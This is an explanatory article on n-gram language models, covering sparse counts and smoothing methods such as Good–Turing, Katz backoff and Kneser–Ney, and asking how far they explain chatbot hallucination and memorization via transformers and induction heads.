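# Do lessons from n-gram language models explain the failures of modern chatbots?

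## What were n-gram models, and why did unseen word sequences break them?

An n-gram language model predicts the next word from the few words before it, using counts of how often short word sequences occur in a large sample of writing. From the 1970s until neural networks displaced them, engineers built such models into speech recognisers, translation systems and spelling correctors. Today's chatbots also produce text by predicting it one piece at a time, but they use a neural network instead of a table of counts. Because the task is the same, people often explain a chatbot's failures (an invented court case, a biography that mixes up two people, a paragraph copied word for word) by comparing them to those of n-gram models, which engineers came to understand well. How far this explanation holds depends on how much the n-gram models' failures came from predicting text rather than from relying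 on counts.

A language model, of either kind, is a probability distribution over text. It assigns every possible sequence of tokens a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. (A token is the unit the model reads and predicts, a word or part of a word. The examples here use whole words.) Nobody can write down a probability for every sentence directly, so language models rely on an identity called the chain rule, which turns the probability of a whole sequence into a product of next-token predictions:

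P(w₁ … wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and to its right is the context, the preceding tokens used to make the prediction. The chain rule is exact and assumes nothing about language, but its later factors are hard to estimate because their contexts are so long that they may never have occurred before. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives the example of estimating how likely "blue" is to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Even the entire web is too small to estimate such probabilities by counting whole sentences.

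The n-gram approximation gets round this by throwing most of the context away. An n-gram is a sequence of n adjacent tokens, and an n-gram model keeps only the last n−1 tokens when it predicts the next one:

P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁) ≈ P(wₖ | wₖ₋ₙ₊₁ … wₖ₋₁)

A bigram model (n = 2) predicts "blue" from "beautifully" alone, ignoring the earlier mentions of the water and the pond. A trigram model (n = 3) uses only "so beautifully". The assumption that the next word depends only on the one or two words before it is wrong as a claim about language, and the people who used it knew that. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, called it "patently false", but it made the counting possible.

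### From Markov's vowels to speech recognition

The idea is older than computers. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov went through the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* by hand and marked each one as a vowel or a consonant. American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013) reports that he counted 8,638 vowels, or 43% of the letters. If each letter were independent of the one before, there would have been about 3,731 pairs of adjacent vowels, but Markov found 1,104. A vowel therefore follows another vowel about 13% of the time and follows a consonant about 66% of the time, so knowing one letter helps a great deal in predicting the next. Markov's aim, as Sabatini (2026) explains in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, was to show that the law of large numbers (averages settle down as a sample grows) can hold for events that depend on one another,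 rather than to predict Russian.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the idea to produce text. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) presented a series of imitations of English, built first from letter frequencies and then from word frequencies. One sample, which reproduced only the word-pair statistics of English, included the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which is nearly English. Shannon noticed that such samples stayed coherent for only about twice the span of text taken into account in building them.

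From 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that models of this type could never fully describe grammar. Jurafsky and Martin write that many linguists then ignored statistical work for decades. Engineers revived it in the 1970s, when Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University independently got n-grams working in speech recognition.

N-gram models in these systems did a different job from a chatbot. *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, a 1992 paper by Brown, deSouza and colleagues at IBM, describes the standard arrangement. The system receives a signal y, such as a sound recording, a sentence in a foreign language or bad typing, and looks for the English word string w with the highest value of P(w) × P(y | w). The language model supplies only P(w), the plausibility of the string as English, while P(y | w) measures how well the string accounts for the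 signal. "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" sound much alike, and the n-gram model was supposed to prefer the first. A poor model led to misheard words, but it could hardly lead to a confident paragraph on a subject nobody had raised, because the recording limited the candidates. Researchers let a model write freely mostly to inspect it, as Shannon had done.

### Counting, and what a single zero does

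Training such a model means counting. The count estimate for a token is the share of a context's occurrences in the training text that were followed by that token:

P(next token | context) = count of (context + next token) ÷ count of (context)

Jurafsky and Martin work this through on three training sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". Each sentence gets a start marker and an end marker so that the model can learn how sentences begin and end. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so the probability of "I" after the start marker is 2/3. "I" occurs three times, twice before "am", so the probability of "am" after "I" is also 2/3. One of the two occurrences of "am" comes before "Sam", and one of the two occurrences of "Sam" ends its sentence, so the probabilities of "Sam" after "am" and of the end marker after "Sam" are both 1/2. The bigram model therefore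 gives "I am Sam" a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9.

The sentence "I do not like ham" is good English, and every word of it is in the training text. Its factors are 2/3, 1/3, 1, 1, then 0 for "ham" after "like", and 1 for the end of the sentence, so their product is 0. The other five factors are all above zero, but one missing pair is enough to make the model treat the sentence as impossible, just like "ham ham ham".

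The zero also ruins the standard measure of quality. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability a model assigns to a test text, scaled by length so that long and short texts are comparable:

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₘ)^(−1/m)

A lower perplexity is better. "I am Sam" involves four predictions, counting the end marker, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 9, about 1.73. Loosely, the model is as uncertain at each step as someone picking among 1.73 equally likely words. For "I do not like ham", the formula divides one by zero, so the perplexity is infinite. A single unseen pair makes the perplexity of a million-word test text infinite too. In a speech recogniser, if P(w) is zero for the correct transcript, then P(w) × P(y | w) is also zero, and the system can never choose that transcript, however clear the recording.

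Unseen word pairs get zero probability because of how the model is estimated. Of all possible bigram probabilities, those estimated from counts make the training text most probable, partly because they leave no probability for pairs that never appear in it. Engineers responded with smoothing, which moves some probability from observed sequences to unobserved ones, and with backoff, which uses a shorter context when the longer one has too little data.

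### Why more text did not cure it

Even a sample much larger than three sentences would leave gaps, because a vocabulary of V words allows V to the power n possible n-grams. IBM's Tangora speech recogniser had a modest vocabulary of about 20,000 words, but its trigram model had over eight trillion parameters. By Jurafsky and Martin's count, Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 tokens, 29,066 of them distinct, which allows some 844 million possible pairs. Even if Shakespeare had never repeated a pair, his complete works could contain only about a tenth of one percent of them.

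Most of those possible pairs are gibberish, and a model loses little if its training text lacks "of the the". The harm comes from reasonable sequences that happen to be missing, and there are many of these because most words are rare. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. The figures in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter fit this pattern for the most common words, with "the" at 6% of the words, "of" at 3% and "a" at 2%, while "polyphonic" is at 0.00018%. Combinations of rare words are far rarer. If two words each occur once in 100,000 words, and occur independently, they will appear side by side about once in ten billion. A larger corpus picks up some of these pairs, but it also brings in new rare words with combinations of their own.

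Sparsity means that most possible word sequences, and many real ones, appear once or never in any training text. Brown and colleagues measured it on 365,893,263 words of English from various sources, with a vocabulary of 260,741 words.

| | Bigrams | Trigrams |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 68 billion | 17.7 quadrillion |
| Occurred at least once | 14,494,217 | 75,349,888 |
| Occurred exactly once | 8,045,024 | 53,737,350 |
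| Expected to be unseen, in new text | 2.2% | 14.7% |

Some 71% of the distinct trigrams in that enormous sample had occurred a single time. The bottom row comes from a formula of Alan Turing's, which divides the number of sequences that occurred exactly once by the size of the sample. A rate of 14.7% may sound tolerable, but a sentence of twenty words contains about twenty trigrams. If the unseen ones were scattered at random, only about one such sentence in 25 would escape a zero. (In practice they cluster, since one odd word spoils three trigrams in a row, and more sentences than that would get through.)

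More text helps, but slowly. Rosenfeld reports that after 38 million words of newspaper articles, a third of the trigrams in new articles from the same source had not appeared before. Compared with the IBM figure, this suggests that nearly ten times as much text reduced the unseen share from a third to about a seventh, though the comparison is rough because the samples are of different kinds of text.

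Short contexts give reliable counts but predict badly. Jurafsky and Martin fitted models to 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, was 962 for a model that used no context, 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams. (The trigram figure can be finite only because the model had some provision for unseen trigrams.) Each added word of context made the text more predictable but left fewer examples of each sequence to count.

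In the complete works of Shakespeare, which the chapter uses to train a four-word model, only seven different tokens follow "It cannot be", and one of the sentences the model generated, "It cannot be but so", comes straight from *King John*. A long context that occurred only once in training is misleading, because the count estimate gives probability 1 to whatever followed it. The designer of an n-gram model therefore had to choose between a short context, which leaves out relevant information, and a long one, for which there are hardly any data. Brown and colleagues wrote that as n increases, the model becomes more accurate but its estimates become less reliable.

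### Transformers, base models and post-training

A transformer, the neural network design behind current chatbots, applies the same chain rule but calculates each prediction instead of looking it up as an n-gram model does. It first converts every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes, for every position in the text, weights over that position and the earlier ones, and mixes in information from them in proportion to the weights. A small network then transforms the result. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Since e to any power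 is positive, the softmax formula never produces an exact zero, so "ham" after "like" would always get some probability. The context can be many thousands of tokens long and need not have occurred before. Similar vectors let a transformer treat similar contexts alike, whereas an n-gram model can use its training text only where the new text repeats the same words.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. During training, the network processes long stretches of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. The training software takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, averages this over many positions, and adjusts the network's weights (billions of them, in a large model) to lower the average, repeating the process over trillions of tokens. Raising e to that average gives the perplexity. N-gram probabilities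 estimated from counts minimise the same average on the training text, within the limits of an n-gram table. Both kinds of model are therefore fitted to the same objective by different means, and that objective doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. Because a base model is trained to continue documents, it may well respond to a question with more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

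Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the network to predict the replies in example conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more probable. The scores may come from a second model trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly. After this, the model's probabilities no longer simply estimate how often one token follows others in human writing, because they also reflect what scored well. N-gram models had no such stage, so the parallel between them and a chatbot is strongest where the base model already shows the failure.

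### Hallucination, memorization and recombination

The proposed parallel between n-gram models and modern chatbots is based mostly on three behaviours. A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. Verbatim memorization occurs when it reproduces a long stretch of training text word for word. Recombination occurs when it joins fragments that appeared separately in the training text into a sequence that did not appear there.

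Even the three-sentence model can both copy and recombine its training text. A program can generate text from the model by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities. If it draws "I" and then "do", the rest of the sentence, "not like green eggs and ham", is certain to follow, because each of those contexts occurred only once in the training text. The result is an exact copy of a training sentence. The program can also generate "Sam I am Sam", with probability 1/36. That sentence is not in the training text, although every pair of adjacent words in it is.

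We can't identify hallucinations from the counts in this way, because memorization and recombination describe how the output relates to the training text, while hallucination describes how it relates to the world. A memorized passage may be false if the original was, and a recombined sentence may be true, as most new sentences in an encyclopedia are. A chatbot that states one chemist's birthplace as another's has both recombined text and hallucinated.

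## How did smoothing and backoff fill the gaps, and what errors did they add?

A smoothing method determines how much probability to take from the word sequences in the training text and how to share it among the missing ones. One invented example can illustrate every method. Suppose a training text of a million words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, contains "drank" ten times. "Tea" follows it five times, "coffee" three times, "juice" once and "cider" once. The count estimates are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and each of the other 9,996 words gets zero. These include "water", a good continuation, and "be", which is almost impossible after "drank". In the whole text, "water" occurs 500 times and "be" 5,000 times, so their shares of all words are 0.0005 and 0.005. The share of "tea" is 0.0004, and the four drinks that follow "drank" together make up 0.001 of the text.

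### Adding to every count

The simplest remedy is to add one to every count, zeros included. If c(…) stands for the number of times a sequence occurs and V for the size of the vocabulary, add-one smoothing gives

P(word | context) = (c(context word) + 1) ÷ (c(context) + V)

The denominator includes V because each of the V words receives one extra count. "Tea" after "drank" now has a probability of 6/10,010, or 0.0006. The 9,996 unseen words get 1/10,010 each. Together they get 99.9% of the total, because the 10,000 added counts far outnumber the 10 real observations.

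Jurafsky and Martin trace add-one smoothing to Laplace's law of succession of 1812. They show how it distorts counts using 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant guide for Berkeley, California, with a vocabulary of 1,446 words. "Want" occurs 927 times in these sentences, and "to" follows it 608 times. Add-one smoothing cuts the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26, as if the pair had occurred only 238 times. The count for "Chinese food" falls by a larger proportion, from 82 to the equivalent of 8.2, because "Chinese" is rarer than "want" and the same 1,446 imaginary observations outnumber its real ones by more.

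Adding a smaller amount α (the Greek letter alpha) helps:

P(word | context) = (c(context word) + α) ÷ (c(context) + αV)

With α = 0.00025, "tea" gets 5.00025/12.5, or 0.40, and all the unseen words together get 0.20. A designer can choose α by trying several values on held-out text, which is text not used for counting. But every unseen word still gets the same 0.00002, so "drank water" is no more probable than "drank be". Chen and Goodman (1998) make the same point with a rare verb in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*. If neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the training text, adding the same amount to every count makes them equally likely, although "the" is far more common than "thou".

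### What words seen once reveal about words never seen

To estimate how much total probability the unseen words should get, we can remove each of the ten words that followed "drank" in turn and check whether it still appears among the other nine. Each "tea" or "coffee" does, but "juice" and "cider" do not, so the removed word would have been new in two cases out of ten. This suggests that the next word after "drank" has about a 0.2 chance of being one that has not followed it before.

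Words that occur exactly once in the data are singletons, and the probability that the next sample is something absent from the data is the missing mass. If n₁ is the number of singletons and N the number of observations, then

missing mass ≈ n₁ ÷ N

This is the formula of Turing's that Brown and colleagues used to predict how many trigrams in new text would be unseen. I. J. Good published the general version in 1953, and it now bears both their names. It rests on a short piece of algebra. If an item has probability p, its chance of turning up exactly r times in N independent draws is

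C(N, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)^(N−r)

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose which r draws they are. Multiply this by p, and the result equals (r+1)/(N+1) times the chance that the item turns up exactly r+1 times in N+1 draws. Adding up over all items, the total probability of everything seen r times is therefore about (r+1) × nᵣ₊₁ ÷ N, where nᵣ₊₁ is the number of items seen r+1 times. Setting r = 0 gives the missing mass. For larger r, sharing the total equally among the nᵣ items gives the Good–Turing estimate, which replaces a count of r with

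r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ ÷ nᵣ

This correction fails when applied to "drank" alone. No word followed "drank" exactly twice, so the corrected count for "juice" and "cider", which each occurred once, is 2 × 0/2 = 0, and two words that did occur are treated as impossible. Ten observations are too few, so the usual solution was to pool all the word pairs in the training text. Suppose that in the imaginary text 90,000 distinct pairs occur once, 23,400 twice, 10,000 three times, 5,700 four times, 4,000 five times and 3,000 six times. Then a pair seen once counts as 2 × 23,400/90,000 = 0.52 of an occurrence, a pair seen three times as 2.28, and a pair seen five times as 4.5. The lowest counts lose the largest share, which makes sense because many pairs seen once occurred by luck.

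The estimate gives the size of the gap but nothing about which unseen words should fill it. (Theories of why chatbots invent facts use the same estimate, with facts in place of word pairs.)

### Borrowing from a shorter context

What separates "water" from a word like "thou" is how often each occurs generally, and a model with a shorter context has that information. Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer of IBM proposed in 1980 to average the two models, a method now known as interpolation:

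P(word | context) = λ × (count estimate for the full context) + (1 − λ) × P(word | shorter context)

The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. In a bigram model, the shorter context is empty, so the last term uses the word's overall share of the text. With λ = 0.8, "tea" gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.0004, which is just over 0.40. "Water" gets 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001. A trigram model applies the formula twice, first to compute the bigram estimate and then to mix that with its own count estimate.

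The weights must be fitted on held-out text. On the training text the best λ is always 1, because nothing fits that text better than its own counts. The best λ also ranges from high for contexts that occur thousands of times to low for contexts that occur once. No one has enough held-out text to fit a separate λ for every context, so Jelinek and Mercer grouped contexts and fitted one λ per group.

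Slava Katz's method of 1987 consults the shorter context only when the longer one has no example of the word, which is backoff in the strict sense:

P(word | context) = dᵣ × r ÷ c(context), if the word followed the context r times
P(word | context) = α(context) × P(word | shorter context), if it never did

Here dᵣ is a discount, the fraction of each count that survives. Katz left counts above five alone, on the ground that they were reliable, and took the discounts for lower counts from the Good–Turing estimate:

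dᵣ = (r*/r − A) ÷ (1 − A), where A = 6 × n₆ ÷ n₁

The correction A discounts low counts slightly more, so that the total freed across the whole text still matches the Good–Turing figure. In the imaginary text, A is 0.2, and the discount factors for counts of one, three and five are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.875. "Tea" therefore gets 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.4375, "coffee" gets 0.21, and "juice" and "cider" get 0.04 each. The remaining 0.2725 goes to the unseen words.

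The normalizing weight α(context), which is unrelated to the α in additive smoothing, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The words unseen in this context make up 0.999 of the text, so α is 0.2725/0.999, or about 0.273. "Water" gets 0.273 × 0.0005 = 0.00014. "Be" gets ten times as much because it is ten times as common, a fault that interpolation shares.

### Fixed discounts and the "San Francisco" problem

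With λ = 0.8, interpolation takes a fifth of every count, so "tea" loses a whole occurrence and "cider" a fifth of one. The Good–Turing figures suggest something different: a pair seen five times loses 0.5 and a pair seen once loses 0.48. Absolute discounting, which Hermann Ney, Ute Essen and Reinhard Kneser published in 1994, subtracts the same amount D from every count above zero:

P(word | context) = max(c(context word) − D, 0) ÷ c(context) + (D × F ÷ c(context)) × P(word | shorter context)

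F is the number of different words that followed the context. With D = 0.5, the four followers of "drank" give up 4 × 0.5/10 = 0.2, the same as the estimated missing mass. "Tea" keeps 0.45 and "cider" 0.05, and each gets a sliver back from the second term. (Ney and colleagues suggested D = n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂), which would be 0.66 here, but 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

A context that has been followed by many different words is more likely to be followed by yet another, and the formula frees more probability in such cases. Ten occurrences of one word would free only 0.05, while ten different words would free 0.5. Witten–Bell smoothing, which came from text compression, also takes this variety into account. It sets the weight of the shorter context to F ÷ (F + c(context)), or 4/14 = 0.29 for "drank".

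Suppose now that "Francisco" also occurs 500 times in the text, always after "San". By overall frequency it is as common as "water", so every method so far makes "drank Francisco" as probable as "drank water" (0.0001 each, with absolute discounting). Yet the text gives good reason to think that "Francisco" won't follow anything except "San". Kneser and Ney's method of 1995 deals with this by changing what the shorter context counts. In place of a word's overall share of the text, it uses the number of different words that come before it:

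P(word | shorter context) = different words seen before this word ÷ different pairs in the text

If the text has 150,000 different word pairs and "water" follows 300 different words, the share for "water" is 0.002. "Francisco" follows only one, so its share is about 0.000007. Multiplying each share by the 0.2 probability that the discount freed gives 0.0004 for "drank water" and about 0.0000013 for "drank Francisco".

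The formula follows from requiring the smoothed model to reproduce each word's overall frequency. Subtracting D = 0.5 from the count of every distinct pair removes 0.5 of an occurrence from "Francisco" in total and 150 from "water". The model must add back exactly those amounts to return both words to 500 expected occurrences. Absolute discounting redistributes the 75,000 freed occurrences by overall frequency, so each word gets back 37.5, which leaves "Francisco" with 537 expected occurrences and "water" with only 387.5. Because each word loses 0.5 for every distinct predecessor, sharing the freed occurrences by number of distinct predecessors restores the amount each word lost.

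Chen and Goodman's modified Kneser–Ney smoothing uses separate discounts for pairs seen once, twice, and three or more times, because they found that the ideal discount rises steeply over the lowest counts and then levels off.

### The Bayesian reading

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a set of beliefs held before seeing the data and revised in light of it. Adding α to every count is equivalent to starting with the belief that all words are equally likely and giving that belief the weight of αV imaginary observations. This prior is called a symmetric Dirichlet distribution. The trouble with add-one smoothing is that the belief is implausible and gets the weight of 10,000 observations.

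David MacKay and Linda Peto put forward a better prior in 1995. In their model, the belief about what follows a context starts from what follows in general, and has the force of m imaginary observations:

P(word | context) = (c(context word) + m × P(word | shorter context)) ÷ (c(context) + m)

With m = 2.5, "tea" gets (5 + 0.001)/12.5, which is the same 0.40 as interpolation gives with λ = 0.8. The formula is interpolation, with λ = c(context) ÷ (c(context) + m). For a context that occurred once, λ is 0.29, so most of the prediction comes from the shorter context. After 1,000 occurrences, λ is 0.998 and the shorter context has almost no effect. The Bayesian argument thus explains why λ should rise with the count, but Chen and Goodman report that MacKay and Peto tested their method on about two million words and found it slightly worse than Jelinek and Mercer's.

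One reason may be that this prior, like ordinary interpolation, takes a fixed proportion of every count in a context. In 2006 the statistician Yee Whye Teh showed that a different prior, the hierarchical Pitman–Yor process, leads to fixed discounts. It treats each word after "drank" as either a repeat of a word that has already followed "drank", with a probability that depends on that word's count minus a discount, or a fresh draw from the shorter context. Only fresh draws count as evidence about the shorter context. In the simplest case, each distinct follower is a fresh draw the first time and a repeat every time after that, and the formula becomes interpolated Kneser–Ney. The 500 occurrences of "San Francisco" then contribute only one observation of "Francisco" to the shorter context. The process also tends to produce a few very common words and many rare ones, as real text does.

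### Which method predicted best

By the late 1990s there were many smoothing methods but little reliable evidence about which to use. Katz had compared his method with two others on a single test set of 100 sentences, where the trigram perplexities were 88, 89 and 91. Chen and Goodman estimated that chance could move the result of a single run by about 1%, roughly the size of the differences such papers reported.

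Their own comparison was much larger. They took text from the Brown corpus (a million words of mixed American prose), three million words of telephone conversations, 130 million words of broadcast news, and 243 million words of newspaper and agency text. Training sets ranged from 100 sentences to about ten million. For each, they set aside three further stretches of 2,500 sentences, used two to tune every method automatically, and tested on the third. They measured each method's cross-entropy, the base-2 logarithm of perplexity, and compared it with a baseline of simple interpolation with one λ for each context length. A drop of 0.15 bits per word means perplexity is about 10% lower.

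Kneser–Ney smoothing and its variants beat every other method at every training size, on all four sources, for both bigrams and trigrams. The modified version did best, beating the baseline on trigrams by up to about 0.25 bits per word, or about 16% lower perplexity. Katz's method and the full version of Jelinek and Mercer's usually came next. Jelinek and Mercer's did better on small training sets, but Katz's overtook it on trigrams somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 sentences. Adding to counts generally did much worse than even the baseline.

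Chen and Goodman found the reason for Kneser–Ney's lead by sorting the test trigrams according to how often each occurred in training. Katz's method gave each group about the right total probability but distributed it poorly within the group. The Kneser–Ney methods were best at distributing it among rare and unseen sequences. Those sequences matter a great deal because, even after ten million training sentences, trigrams that had never occurred accounted for about 40% of the baseline's cross-entropy.

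These gains carried over modestly to speech recognition. Across 20 trigram models that differed in smoothing method and training size, the word error rate was about 5.4 percentage points lower for each one-bit reduction in cross-entropy. The best method beat a mediocre one by around 0.2 bits, which corresponds to a word error rate about one percentage point lower.

Smoothing methods that rely on singletons, word sequences seen only once, can fail when training text is duplicated. Chen and Goodman found that several methods did much worse when trained on 30,000 telephone sentences than on slightly fewer or slightly more. They traced this to a long passage that appeared twice in the training text. The repetition turned many singletons into word pairs and triples seen twice, so methods that set their discounts from the number of singletons wrongly estimated how much new text would be unfamiliar.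 Modified Kneser–Ney avoided this error because its discounts came from held-out text.

### Stupid backoff and very large corpora

All of these methods take some trouble to make the probabilities add up to 1. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, dropped the requirement. Working at Google, they wanted to train on up to two trillion tokens, roughly 8,000 times as much as Chen and Goodman's largest collection, and their models held up to 300 billion n-grams. Their "stupid backoff" uses the plain count estimate when the sequence occurred in training and otherwise multiplies the score from the shorter context by a constant:

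S(word | context) = c(context word) ÷ c(context), if the count is above zero
S(word | context) = 0.4 × S(word | shorter context), otherwise

"Tea" keeps its full 0.5 and "water" gets 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.0002. The scores for all words after "drank" add up to about 1.4, so they are not probabilities and can't be used to calculate a meaningful perplexity. A translation system can still use them, because it only needs to rank candidate sentences. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) point out that the scores come straight from relative frequencies, with no normalizing step, which makes it easier to split the work among many machines.

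As the training data grew, translations with stupid backoff approached the quality of those with Kneser–Ney. A likely reason is that a larger text contains more of the sequences the system has to score, so the system uses the fallback rule less often and the rule's crudeness does less harm. That result is about ranking translations, where the foreign sentence already limits the choices. It doesn't show that careful smoothing stops mattering when a model generates text freely.

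The table gives the result of each method for the word after "drank". For Kneser–Ney, it assumes that 450 different words come before "be".

| Method | tea | cider | water | be | Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count estimate | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Add-α (α = 0.00025) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Jelinek–Mercer (λ = 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
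| Katz | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.00014 | 0.0014 | 0.00014 |
| Absolute discounting (D = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Kneser–Ney (D = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0000013 |
| Stupid backoff (scores) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

### What errors smoothing added

Every smoothed row gives "drank be" some probability, and even Kneser–Ney ranks it above "drank water". The total probability set aside for new words may be about right, since a word other than the four drinks probably will follow "drank" about a fifth of the time, but the model has very little information for choosing which word. In a speech recogniser, the sound of "water" rules out "be", but a program that generates text by drawing words at random has no such check. With λ = 0.8, one draw in five after "drank" comes from the general vocabulary, most likely producing a word such as "the" or "of",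 whether it fits or not. At that rate, about 99% of twenty-word sentences would contain at least one such draw.

More text only partly fixes this, because smoothing formulas treat accidental and systematic gaps alike. Suppose "drank" occurred 10,000 times and "be" never followed it. If the two words were unrelated, "be" would have followed "drank" about 50 times by chance, so its absence is strong evidence that the pair is ungrammatical. Absolute discounting reserves less probability for unseen words after a word as common as "drank", but it still gives "be" a share in proportion to its overall frequency.

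Backoff causes a different kind of error, in text that is much more fluent. Suppose a trigram model has to continue "the camel drank", but "camel drank" never occurred in training. The model falls back on "drank" alone and, with Kneser–Ney, gives "tea" a probability of 0.45. "The camel drank tea" is fluent and every pair of adjacent words in it is reasonable, but the model has ignored "camel", the word that should have ruled out "tea". The probability doesn't reveal this, because "tea" would also get 0.45 after "the vicar drank" if that context were missing too. Backoff always drops the word farthest from the prediction, regardless of how informative it is, so a four-gram model that has never seen "camel quickly drank" drops "camel" and keeps "quickly".

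If smoothing is too weak, the model becomes overconfident instead. Suppose "vicar drank" occurred once in training, before "sherry". A discount of 0.5 gives "sherry" a probability of about 0.5, while a discount of 0.1 gives it about 0.9 from a single sentence. Chen and Goodman found a real case of this in their baseline, which assigned far too much probability to sequences with low counts. At most training sizes, deleting every trigram seen only once improved the baseline's predictions. The same deletion made modified Kneser–Ney worse, so those trigrams were useful to a model that discounted them properly. Tuning on held-out text picks the amount of smoothing that gives the lowest average perplexity, but that amount can still be badly wrong for a particular context.

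## Do transformers smooth and back off too?

Transformers run into sparsity too. Designers of n-gram models handle it with an explicit smoothing formula. Transformers have no such formula built in, so researchers have had to run experiments to find out whether training produces something equivalent.

Their experiments concern both the training corpus, whose statistics shape the network's weights, and the prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. The n-gram models described so far take their counts only from the training corpus. If a story introduces a character called Zorvane Pell, such a model has no entry for "Zorvane", however often the story repeats the name. A transformer will usually predict "Pell" after the second "Zorvane", because it can also use the statistics of the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights.

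### Induction heads

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention mechanisms in parallel, called heads, and each head weights the earlier tokens in its own way. An induction head finds an earlier match for the current context and predicts what followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it raises that token's probability.

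This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Pell" also carries the information "preceded by Zorvane". When "Zorvane" comes up again, the second head compares it with what the earlier positions carry, finds the match at "Pell" and copies "Pell" into the prediction. One layer is not enough because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "Pell" and the second "Zorvane" have no information in common until the first layer has done this copying.

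The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. An induction head therefore resembles a bigram model that counts in the prompt, not a stored table of n-grams. If three different words have followed "Zorvane" in the story, a simple induction head spreads its attention over all three, and the probability it gives each word is the count estimate from the prompt.

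Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. In small models, switching off the induction heads removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was only indirect, such as the coincidence in timing.

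### How a partial match becomes smoothing

A prompt is a very small corpus, so a head that counted only exact matches would have the n-gram model's sparse-data problem, but worse. Mathematical studies of induction heads had mostly assumed exact matching because they treated attention as all or nothing. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) works out what these heads compute when their attention weights are finite, as they are in any real transformer.

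They proved that a simplified two-layer transformer can do the following with contexts of k tokens. The first layer has k heads. One copies the token one place back, the next copies the token two places back, and so on, so that every position ends up carrying its own token and the k tokens before it. The second layer has a single head, which compares the last k tokens of the prompt with the k tokens before each earlier position. Every token that agrees adds an amount β (beta) to that position's score. After the softmax, each agreeing token multiplies the position's weight by e^β. Finally, the head averages the tokens at all these positions, using the weights:

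P(token) = (e^κ ÷ V + Σ e^(β|M|) × N_M(token)) ÷ (e^κ + Σ e^(β|M|) × N_M)

The sums run over every pattern of agreement M. For two-token contexts, the patterns are a match on both tokens, on the nearer one only, on the farther one only, and on neither. |M| is the number of tokens that agree, N_M is the number of earlier positions with exactly that pattern, and N_M(token) is how many of those positions hold the given token. V is the size of the vocabulary. The terms with κ (kappa) are present only if the prompt opens with a special marker, so we can ignore them for now.

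Suppose a prompt ends with "camel drank". Earlier in it, "camel drank" occurred once, before "water". The pairs "vicar drank", "nurse drank" and "pilot drank" also occurred once each, all before "tea". That makes one full match for "water" and three half matches for "tea". Ignoring the rest of the prompt, the result depends on e^β:

| | Weight of a full match | Weight of a half match | water | tea |
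|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^β = 3 | 9 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| e^β = 10 | 100 | 10 | 77% | 23% |
| e^β = 3 or 10, without the full match | – | 3 or 10 | 0% | 100% |

An exact count would give "water" a probability of 100%, based on one sentence. In the circuit, the three half matches lower that probability. When there is no full match, "tea" gets 100%, even though the circuit has no separate rule for backing off.

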